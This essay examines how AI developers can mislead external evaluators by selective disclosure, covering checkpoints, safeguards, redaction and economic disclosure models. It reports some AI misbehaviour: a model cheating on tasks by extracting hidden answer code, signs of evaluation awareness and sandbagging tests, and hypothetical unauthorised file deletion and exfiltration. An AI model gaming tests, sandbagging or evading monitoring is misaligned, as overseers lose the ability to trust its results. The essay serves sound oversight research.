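# Ensuring that external AI evaluators are not misled by selective disclosure

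## What an external evaluator sees, and who decides it

In an external AI evaluation, people who do not work for an AI company assess that company or one of its models. These evaluations are mostly voluntary, and most involve a few large companies. Outside teams have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies could lose control of advanced AI agents, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

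The *developer* builds the model and holds the evidence about it. The *evaluator* is the outside person or body that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence. The *reader* is anyone who relies on the evaluator's report, such as a regulator, a business customer or a member of the public. Readers can seldom question the developer directly, so they depend on the evaluator. The evaluator in turn depends on the developer for *access*, meaning what the evaluator can query, read, copy or ask about.

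*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators have only the access that any customer has. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what the evaluator may publish, and the assessment's *scope*, meaning the questions, systems, dates and records it covers. This allows *selective disclosure*, in which the developer shows true evidence but withholds other evidence that would change the conclusion.

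### From the developer's systems to the published report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron in April and invites an evaluator to assess it before then. The developer chooses which version of the model the evaluator gets. Training takes months, and the developer saves versions, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. If the evaluator gets a checkpoint from early March, and three more weeks of training make Heron far better at breaking into computer networks, the evaluator's findings will hold for that checkpoint but not for the product customers use. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change a good deal during a long evaluation period, so that the version being tested no longer matches the one the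 developer releases.

An evaluator's findings depend as much on which safeguards are on as on which checkpoint it tests. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain prompts and answers. An evaluator testing whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen, with every safeguard on, may record 98 refusals in 100 attempts and learn almost nothing about what Heron can do without them. Anyone who later gets round the safeguards will have access to those capabilities. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, though testing this model cannot show how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI, organisations that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biological risks worked with the model both with and without its safeguards.

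The result also depends on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Much of this lies in the harness, the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep track of a long task and retry after a mistake. If Heron's customers will use it with a web browser and a command line but the evaluator gets only a chat window, Heron could fail a task in the evaluation that it would complete for a customer. The amount of computation also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cyberattack exercise with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and then with 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A score obtained on a tight budget is therefore a lower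 bound on what the model can do, whoever set the budget.

To answer questions about what a model has already done, an evaluator needs records. The basic one is the *transcript*, which records a single run of the model, including its actions and, if the developer supplies it, its *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Suppose the evaluator asks whether Heron has been deleting files without permission while working inside the company. Staff hand over 500 transcripts from March, all genuine and complete. But they had fixed the fault on the last day of February, and the February transcripts contain a dozen deletions. Staff can also mislead the evaluator by accident, for example if they search for the word "delete" and miss the runs in which Heron overwrote a file.

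Staff know things that no file contains, so it matters which staff evaluators can interview. Heron's developer might offer interviews with the head of safety and the manager who approved the release, both of whom answer truthfully, but leave out the engineer who ran the deletion tests and advised against release.

A narrow question can mislead an evaluator as much as missing evidence can. Suppose the agreed question is whether the developer's monitoring system notices when Heron tries to copy files out of the company. The evaluator stages 50 attempts, the system catches 48, and the report gives that figure. But the system monitors only half of the company's internal use of Heron, and the report omits this because coverage was not in the agreed scope.

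The time allowed also limits what an evaluator can find. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with the one week that evaluators had for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run the tests it already has, but it usually cannot build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. With Heron, the evaluator might spend two of its five days connecting its software and discover on the fifth that Heron failed the hardest tasks because a tool was broken, not because it lacked the ability. The evaluator could then report only a result it distrusts.

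Finally, developers can limit what evaluators publish. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published require evaluators to submit their work for written approval before publication, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Developers may also ask for *redaction*, the removal of material from a report before publication. If Heron passes nine tests and fails a tenth, and the developer redacts the tenth because it describes an unreleased product, readers see only the nine passes.

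How much such a right matters depends partly on how the developer uses it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidential material but would not interfere with the conclusions. METR changed no conclusions because of the review. It still told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such a warning is useful because readers could not have inferred it from the findings.

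Nearly all these choices arose in a single case in the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the case from the evaluators' side.

### Lies, ignorance and models that recognise a test

Selective disclosure is harder for an evaluator to catch than lying. If Heron's developer states that the model caused no incidents in May, and the logs show three, anyone with the logs can prove the statement false. If the developer instead describes two of the incidents accurately and omits the third, everything it said will check out, so the evaluator has to look for what is missing.

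A developer may also leave something out because it does not know about it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some minor instances of misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests had not caught, and took them as a hint that there might be others nobody had yet detected. That gap came from the limits of the tests. But not knowing is sometimes hard to separate from withholding, because a developer that suspects a problem can choose not to test for it and then have no results to hand over when the evaluator asks.

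The model itself can distort an evaluation. *Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested, and *sandbagging* is when it deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend).

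This can happen even when a developer hides nothing, and the model's behaviour may mislead the developer too. Disclosure still matters, though, because Apollo needed the model's reasoning to see the signs of awareness. If OpenAI had supplied only the answers, Apollo would have had the reassuring evidence without those signs.

Government bodies use "selective disclosure" approvingly in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, where it means that evaluators should withhold details that could do harm: questions about how to make weapons, methods for defeating safeguards, and test items that would become useless if they entered a model's training data. An evaluator can withhold these and still describe in general terms what it tested and what it found. By contrast, selective disclosure as defined above withholds information that would have changed the finding.

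### Legitimate reasons to withhold

Developers have similar reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each word may be able to infer parts of its design, which a competitor would like to know. A helpful-only model would be valuable to someone planning a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, list all these risks, along with the staff time that access requires, and think that technical and legal precautions can probably contain them.

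METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, these incidents give developers some grounds for keeping their most dangerous material on their own premises for security reasons.

Withholding material does not by itself show that a developer intends to mislead. But if the withheld transcripts would have changed the evaluator's conclusion, that conclusion is wrong even if there were sound security reasons for withholding them. It is more useful for an evaluator to ask whether the missing material could change the conclusion, and whether there is a safer way to see it, such as reading it on site. Some developers now go further and let an *embedded evaluator* work inside the company with some or all of the resources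 its staff use.

### Testing a model and reviewing the developer's evidence

How much harm an omission does depends on the evaluator's job. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates fact generation from evidence analysis. An evaluator generates facts when it runs its own tests, such as setting a model tasks or trying to break its safeguards. It analyses evidence when it judges whether facts that mostly come from the developer support the developer's conclusion. Buck complains that writing on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, often conflates the two, although they call for different skills and perhaps different organisations.

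METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly fact generation. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR then ran its own software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model should succeed at it half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Because METR had run the tasks itself, it could report both figures and show readers how much the estimate depended on the treatment of cheating.

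A tester with direct access to the model can vary a question, repeat it, or follow up on an odd answer. The developer can still supply the wrong model or allow too little time, but it cannot choose which of the model's answers the tester sees. Few evaluations consist of testing alone, however. METR considered none of its figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of existing models.

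A reviewer starts from a fixed set of documents. It can check whether the figures agree with one another and whether the argument follows, and it can ask for more. But if the documents describe five incidents, they may contain no sign of a sixth, and the reviewer has no model to query about it. The developer's staff may already have made every choice described above before the reviewer arrived, including which checkpoint to test, how much effort to put into testing it, and which runs to write up.

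Review is sometimes the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself. Over several weeks it shared its methods and results with outside reviewers, whose advice changed the final procedure. Buck suspects that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts. If that is right, external evaluators will rely more on review, and so depend more on what developers supply. Reviews and direct evaluations by outsiders are both already common. In the autumn of 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and, within seven weeks, reviews of two sections of a risk report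 that Anthropic had written itself.

METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates what a reviewer can do with Anthropic's unredacted risk report and other materials. METR thought Anthropic had presented its evidence mostly clearly, but objected to the reasoning in several places. It also doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that did not have to come from Anthropic.

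## What a reader can infer when a developer withholds evidence

A reviewer who cannot see what a developer withheld can still ask why the developer showed what it did. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since around 1980, mostly using the example of a company selling goods or shares to less-informed buyers. They start from *unravelling*, the result that, under certain conditions, everyone has to disclose because readers are suspicious of silence. Those conditions often fail in AI evaluation, and how much a developer can hide depends on which of them fail.

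### How suspicion forces disclosure

In a simple example, every model has a safety level from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and readers think each level is equally likely. The developer of a model called Heron knows Heron's level. It can publish proof of the level or publish nothing, and it wants readers to think the level is as high as possible.

Suppose models are spread evenly across levels 1 to 5. If developers never published their models' levels, readers would estimate every model at 3, the average. A developer with a level 5 model would therefore gain by publishing. Readers can work this out, so they take silence to mean a level between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5. A developer with a level 4 model then gains by publishing, and the average for silence drops to 2. Developers with level 3 models publish next, which lowers the average to 1.5, and then those with level 2 models publish. Readers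 can therefore infer that a developer who stays silent has a level 1 model.

These steps take place in the reader's reasoning, not over time. A developer that expects readers to reason this way publishes at once, unless it is at level 1, where it has nothing to gain. The argument also works for a continuous score. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on disclosure (Jiang, 2025), uses the example of a company whose value could be anywhere between 0 and 1. As buyers repeat this reasoning, the price they will pay for a silent company falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and so on towards zero.

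Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Milgrom suggests that the same model fits a regulated firm and its regulator. In his proof, the salesman could always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimates can therefore only be too high or exactly right. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so none of the estimates can be too high unless others are too low. They must therefore all be exactly right, which means that any facts the salesman conceals would not change the buyer's estimate.

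The result also applies to vague statements. Milgrom notes that if a salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. Heron's developer might announce that Heron scored below 50% on a hacking test, where a low score is reassuring. A sceptical reader would assume the score was just under 50%, because a developer whose model scored 10% would have published that figure.

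Unravelling depends on four premises: the developer cannot forge evidence, disclosure is free, readers know that the evidence exists, and readers are sceptical enough to infer that withheld evidence is unfavourable. Milgrom admits that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An evaluator can hardly ever check such a statement from an AI company.

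Disclosure also depends on readers acting on what they learn. Milgrom's model has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He sets this outcome aside as unnatural because a buyer would not really ignore precise information. Still, if regulators and customers would treat Heron the same way whatever its developer published, the developer would lose nothing by staying silent.

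Without the ban on forgery, every developer would claim level 5, and readers would learn nothing from the claim. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can make without penalty and no one can check, and they model them separately. Independent testing by an evaluator, or a law that punishes false statements, brings an AI developer closer to the assumption that everything it discloses is true. The models below all keep that assumption and relax the others.

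### When the developer may have nothing to show

Milgrom thought it promising to study cases where the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman has, but he left that to others. Ronald Dye studied a simple version in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In their model, a manager may or may not have received information, and a manager who has received none cannot prove it. When the manager is silent, investors cannot tell whether he has no information or is withholding bad news.

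When an evaluator asks whether Heron deletes files without permission, the developer may reply that it has no results to share. That may mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it and Heron did badly.

A short calculation shows how much a developer can hide this way. Let *p* be the probability that the developer has a test result. The result is a safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and higher scores are safer. The developer publishes scores above a threshold *t* and hides those below it.

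Readers who meet silence have two cases to weigh. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and their best estimate of the model's safety is the overall average, 1/2. With probability p × t there is a result and it lies below the threshold, where scores average t/2. The estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. If it did better by publishing, developers with slightly lower scores would publish too, and the threshold would be lower. So the estimate after silence must equal t. Setting the expression equal to t and rearranging gives

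t² = (1 − p) × (1 − t)²

Now write *s* for the square root of 1 − p. Taking square roots of both sides gives t = s × (1 − t), and therefore

t = s / (1 + s)

At p = 0.75, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. At p = 0.99, s is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/11. By the same algebra, the overall chance of silence is s, and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that a result exists (p) | Developer hides scores below (t) | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
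|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Because some silent developers have no result, readers can't be sure that any particular silent developer is hiding one. Jiang calls this the "benefit of doubt". It shrinks as p, the probability that a developer has a result, rises. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) isolates this effect by showing that if the threshold for publishing stays fixed, a higher p makes silence more likely to reflect concealment. Readers then lower their estimate of silent developers, so developers with scores just under the old threshold now do better by publishing.

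This is why proof that evidence exists is useful even to an evaluator who has not seen the evidence. Suppose the evaluator finds an entry in a computing log showing that staff ran the deletion test on 3 March. For that test, p is now 1, and the evaluator no longer has to allow for the possibility that nobody ran it. The evaluator can ask for the result and treat a refusal as a sign that the result was bad.

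Near-certainty that a result exists constrains the developer much less than proof does, however. As p rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the chance that the developer has no result falls 25-fold, but the threshold falls less than fourfold. When readers are 99% sure that a result exists, the developer can still hide the worst eleventh of possible scores, which are the ones a safety evaluator cares about most.

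The value of p also changes over time. Jiang infers that a company is more likely to disclose bad news as the date of its earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that its managers know the figures. Three months before Heron's release, a reader could believe that its developer had not yet tested it for file deletion. That is harder to believe on release day, so the same silence should worry readers more.

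News from outside can expose earlier withholding. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which investors learn bad news independently and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. The managers must have had that information already. If customers complained that Heron was deleting their files, and the developer replied the next day with a month-old test showing deletions in only 2% of tasks, readers would learn both that the problem was smaller than they had feared and that the developer had withheld the test for a month.

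A reader can set a lower limit on a silent developer's expected score without knowing how that developer decides what to publish. Smith's lecture notes on these models, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cite a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) that the estimate at the threshold is the lowest that any policy of withholding could justify. With p = 0.75, for example, the true average score when a developer is silent cannot be below 1/3, whichever results the developer chooses to hide. If 0.75 is right, a reader who uses 1/3 may be too harsh on a silent developer but will not, on average, be too generous.

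In this model, a good reputation does not make a developer more forthcoming. Readers expect higher scores from a respected developer, so they assume a higher score when it stays silent, and it can withhold scores up to a higher threshold. Smith shows that if scores follow a bell curve, the threshold rises exactly as much as the average score, so the respected developer stays silent just as often as the others.

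### When disclosure is costly

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia dropped a different premise. His manager certainly has the information, and investors know it, but disclosing it has a cost *c*. Take the score between 0 and 1 again. A developer that publishes a score of t ends up with t − c. If it stays silent, readers estimate it at the average of the scores below the threshold, t/2. At the threshold the two are equal:

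t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the cost of publishing is 0.1, developers hide every score below 0.2, and readers estimate a silent developer's score at 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

Proof that the evidence exists does not help here, because readers already know it exists. A developer with a score of 0.15 still has good reason to stay silent, because publishing would raise readers' estimate of its score by only 0.05, at a cost of 0.1. Readers therefore cannot distinguish it from a silent developer with a score of 0.01.

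For an AI company, the most familiar cost of publishing is the loss of a trade secret. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that when algorithms make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, claims of trade secrecy can shield behaviour that goes against the public interest, and that regulators should not accept these claims at face value. Verrecchia's model supports their caution. Suppose publishing would cost Heron's developer 0.1, but the developer persuades readers that the cost is 0.3. Readers then expect companies to stay silent if they score below 0.6, and they estimate a silent developer's score at 0.3. Heron's developer now publishes only if its score is above 0.4, rather than 0.2, so exaggerating the cost has doubled the range of results it can hide.

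Cofone and Strandburg think that far less secrecy is justifiable than people commonly assume, because a company can disclose in part, in stages, or only to certain audiences. In the model, this lowers the cost, c. If an evaluator reads the test results at the developer's office and takes no copies, competitors learn little, and c might fall from 0.1 to 0.02, which would lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.04.

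The model assumes that disclosure costs the same for every result, and Smith notes that this assumption is often criticized. In practice, good news may cost more to reveal. If Heron's developer has found an unusually effective way to stop a model deleting files, it may keep quiet so that competitors can't copy the method. Smith cites Alfred Wagenhofer (1990), who found that a company may disclose only middling values when good news could provoke someone to act against it. Where that is plausible, readers should draw a weaker conclusion from silence, because the developer may be withholding very good results as well as bad ones.

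The choice between the two models depends on the test. Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's where results arrive at unknown times, as with clinical trials. A large AI developer that withholds its score on a test it runs for every release cannot plausibly claim not to know the score. It is more likely withholding the score because disclosure is costly, or because it is confident that nobody will mind. If the test is unusual, such as one for file deletion during internal use, the evaluator first has to find out whether anyone ran it.

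### Whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the fourth premise in a laboratory by pairing senders, who held private information, with receivers, who did not. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, at least without repeated feedback.

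*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) builds on this design, and the simpler of its two games closely resembles the five safety levels above. The sender sees a number drawn from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. In theory, the sender should reveal any number above 1, and the receiver should guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

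Senders revealed 1s and 2s only 16.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for all numbers. If all five numbers came up equally often, nearly four-fifths of the hidden ones were 1s or 2s. Yet receivers who saw no number guessed close to 3, the average of all five, as if silence carried no information. Senders therefore did better by hiding a 1 or a 2.

Farina and Leccese report that in several experiments, including a version of Jin and colleagues' game with feedback, players tended to behave more as theory predicts as they gained experience. Receivers in those games found out what had been withheld. People who read AI evaluations seldom do, so the results without feedback are probably a better guide to how they behave.

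Credulous readers only partly explain why disclosure is incomplete. Farina and Leccese mention an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) in which people failed to disclose everything even though the receiver was a computer that could not be naive. It seems that some senders do not follow the chain of reasoning to its end. When experimenters allowed for the possibility that the sender had no information, as Dye did, the results were broadly in line with the theory.

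Evidence from real markets also shows incomplete unravelling. In one of the field studies that Farina and Leccese cite, Alan Mathios (2000) compared salad dressings sold in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Beforehand, all the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, which is roughly what the theory predicts for a partly unravelled market. But after labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, the new labels would have changed little.

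Smith reports a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), which found that managers forecast bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. The basic models leave out both motives because they assume that managers care only about today's share price. An AI developer that will need evaluators' trust again has a similar reason to reveal a poor result. So a reader who assumes the worst whenever a developer withholds evidence will sometimes be unfair, but the experiments suggest that readers are more often too trusting.

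### The right to leave an assessment unannounced

A developer can keep p low by contract. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes one arrangement in which a sender hires a trusted third party to certify the sender's findings but can stop the certifier from reporting anything. Any report the certifier makes is true. An AI developer has the same option if its contract lets it keep an entire assessment confidential, including the fact that it took place.

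Suppose readers think there is a 36% chance that a developer in Heron's position has commissioned a private assessment. By the formula above, the developer can withhold any score below 0.44, which is almost the whole lower half of the range. Readers will mostly take its silence to mean that no assessment happened, and they will be right four times out of five. The evaluator's honesty and skill do not help readers, because they never see the evaluator's bad reports.

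The developer can hide less if it and the evaluator must announce the assessment when it begins. Some assessments will still produce no result for innocent reasons, such as a technical failure. If there is a 96% chance of a result, the developer can hide only scores below 0.17. Announcing the assessment after the result is known does not have this effect, because the developer will announce only the assessments that went well.

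A developer's right to block particular conclusions causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Readers who do not know that the right exists will not wonder what is missing. Readers who know that it exists, but not whether the developer used it, are in the same position as Jung and Kwon's investors. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR avoided this doubt by telling readers both that the right existed and whether the developer had used it. An evaluator whose contract forbids it to mention a blocked conclusion cannot do the same.

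### Where the models fit AI poorly

In all these models, everyone agrees on which evidence is good news. Evidence is "more favourable" in Milgrom's sense if it raises a buyer's estimate of a single quantity, such as quality, whatever the buyer believed beforehand. People seldom agree on which evidence about an AI model is good news. A high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator but attract a customer who wants to test their own network's security. If Heron's developer leaves the score out, a reader cannot tell whether it was high enough to worry regulators or too low to attract customers.

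Evidence about AI also has many dimensions, and a developer can disclose some and withhold others. Farina and Leccese's second game gave the sender two numbers instead of one, and the sender could reveal both, either or neither. In theory, a sender who reveals only one number must be hiding a 1. Having two numbers made senders more open. They revealed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, about twice as often as in the one-number game, and 65% of numbers overall. Senders expected receivers to be suspicious, especially of someone who revealed only one number, but receivers were no more suspicious than in the one-number game.

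That result gives some reason to list the items a developer should report on, since an obvious gap may embarrass the developer into filling it even if readers would not have noticed. But the players knew there were exactly two numbers, whereas someone reading about Heron does not know how many tests its developer ran and so may not see that anything is missing. Even a reader who knows the number of tests may have time for only a few results, and Milgrom showed that the developer can then report the most favourable ones.

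A further difficulty is that an AI developer chooses whether to run a test, whereas in Dye's model chance decides whether a manager has information. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) treats gathering evidence as a choice. In an example with a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sender gathers evidence only if the cost of learning is fairly low and the cost of certification is neither too high nor too low. Otherwise it gathers none, and either always discloses or never does.

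Sceptical readers can discourage a developer from testing. If readers always learn the result, or assume the worst when they don't, a test will sometimes raise their estimate of Heron and sometimes lower it. When readers reason correctly, these changes average out to zero, so the developer can expect no net gain in their opinion from a test it has to pay for. Smith similarly argues that when disclosure is costly, a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Not running the test has much the same effect as that commitment. The developer still has reasons to run it, above all that it may want to find and fix a fault before customers find it.

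Suppose that engineers suspect Heron of deleting files, and their manager decides not to test for it. When the evaluator asks for results, the developer can truthfully reply that there are none, and a search of the computing logs will find none. Readers who don't know about the engineers' suspicion will estimate Heron at the average, 1/2, which is higher than their estimate would be if they believed the developer was hiding a result. The evaluator can learn more by asking staff which tests they decided against, or by running the deletion test itself.

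## When the developer runs many tests and shows the best

A developer that does run the deletion test can run it again if it dislikes the result. Suppose Heron's developer runs the test ten times and gives the evaluator the best of the ten scores. An evaluator who examines that run in detail will find nothing wrong, because the score is genuine. But the score is a poor guide to how Heron usually behaves, because the developer picked it for being high.

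### How far the best result overstates quality

Scores differ between runs of the same test, partly because a model's answers involve chance. Suppose that Heron's true score is 70 out of 100, where higher is safer, and that single runs follow a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of n runs falls below x only if every run does, so if the chance of one run falling below x is F(x), the chance for the best of n is F(x) to the power n. The best score therefore averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true score for ten runs and 2.0 for 27, which for Heron is about 76 and 78.

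Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness. If an unsafe model passes by luck 30% of the time, it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so it passes at least once in ten tries with probability of about 0.97.

| Number of runs | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one lucky pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97% |
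| 27 | 2.0 | over 99.9% |

Most of the inflation comes early. Going from one run to three adds more to the best score than going from ten to 27.

A reader who knows n can correct for this. If the developer shows a score of 76 and discloses that it is the best of ten runs, the reader can subtract about 6 points to get 70. Without n, the reader doesn't know how much to subtract. The right estimate is 76 if the developer ran the test once and 68 if it ran the test 27 times, and the transcript of the best run doesn't help distinguish these cases.

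When a developer reports a pass, knowing the number of attempts, n, mostly helps the reader see how weak that evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks Heron is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes 95% of the time. A pass on a single run raises the reader's probability that Heron is safe to 76%. If the developer had ten attempts and would have shown any pass it got, a pass raises that probability only to 51%.

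The arithmetic assumes that each run's error is independent of the others. If all ten runs use the same badly written questions, they share an error that neither the correction nor averaging the ten results will remove.

For dangerous abilities, the bias is in the opposite direction, because a developer that wants Heron to look harmless will show its lowest hacking score. An evaluator may have good reason to report the highest score, since an attacker can also try many times.

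### When the number of tests is private

In the models of the previous section, readers were unsure whether a result existed. Here they know that results exist but not how many. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a sender who shows checkable results to a receiver who cannot see how much research the sender did. Being unobserved leaves the sender worse off. If readers expect ten runs, a developer that ran six and shows all six cannot prove that it isn't hiding four more, and readers will assume those four went badly. In Henry's equilibrium, the sender therefore does more research than it would if the receiver could watch, and discloses all of it.

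Henry concludes that a rule forcing senders to disclose everything can do harm, because it removes their reason to do the extra research, which can benefit society. But Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and these strengthen the argument for such a rule.

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model a sender who gathers imperfect signals one at a time, in private, and can hide the unfavourable ones. The sender can still persuade the receiver if the signals are precise enough and the sender shows enough favourable ones. Suppose, for example, that a safe model passes 90% of runs and an unsafe one 30%. To collect ten passes, the safe model's developer needs about 11 runs on average, and the unsafe model's developer about 33. If runs are expensive, the second developer may give up, so ten passes are good evidence of safety even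 if readers never learn how many runs failed. With a less precise test that safe models pass 60% of the time and unsafe ones 50%, the averages are about 17 and 20, so ten passes are only weak evidence.

Private experiments can leave the receiver better informed than public ones, because a receiver who suspects hidden failures demands stronger proof. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) found this in the equilibria it examined, where the sender also persuaded less often than under public experimentation.

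These results depend on readers understanding the developer's incentives and knowing roughly what a test costs. Many AI tests are cheap to repeat. If 33 runs cost Heron's developer a few hundred dollars, requiring ten passes will not deter developers, and readers would have to demand far more. The experiments described earlier also suggest that many readers will not demand anything.

### When a selected result is more informative

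Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic sample selection* that the highest results from a larger batch can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on the noise. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* explains this with the example of an examiner who can either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose from a longer list.

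Selection helps the reader when the noise follows a bell curve. The error in a single random run of Heron's test has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the reader takes the best of ten runs and subtracts the expected excess, the standard deviation falls to 2.3 points, because very high scores are rare in a bell curve and the best of ten lands in a narrow band. But Heron might occasionally come across leaked answers, so that a few runs score far too high. If the errors have the same standard deviation of 4 but follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the error in the corrected best of ten has a standard deviation of 5 points, and a random run would have been better.

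The exact condition depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density of a score divided by the probability of a lower one. When noise is added to the true score, selection helps if the logarithm of this rate curves downward as the noise increases, and harms if it curves upward. In an early draft, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) placed the dividing line at the Gumbel distribution.

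This is a weak defence of a developer that shows only its best run. It compares the best run with one random run, but the average of all ten would miss by only 1.3 points. The main result also applies only when the reader anticipates the selection; Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) treated uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. A reader who mistakes Heron's 76 for an ordinary run subtracts nothing for selection and gets none of the benefit.

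### The antidepressant trials

Medicine offers a rare chance to compare a selected record with a nearly complete one. Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts Rosenthal's worst case, in which a field's journals contain only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

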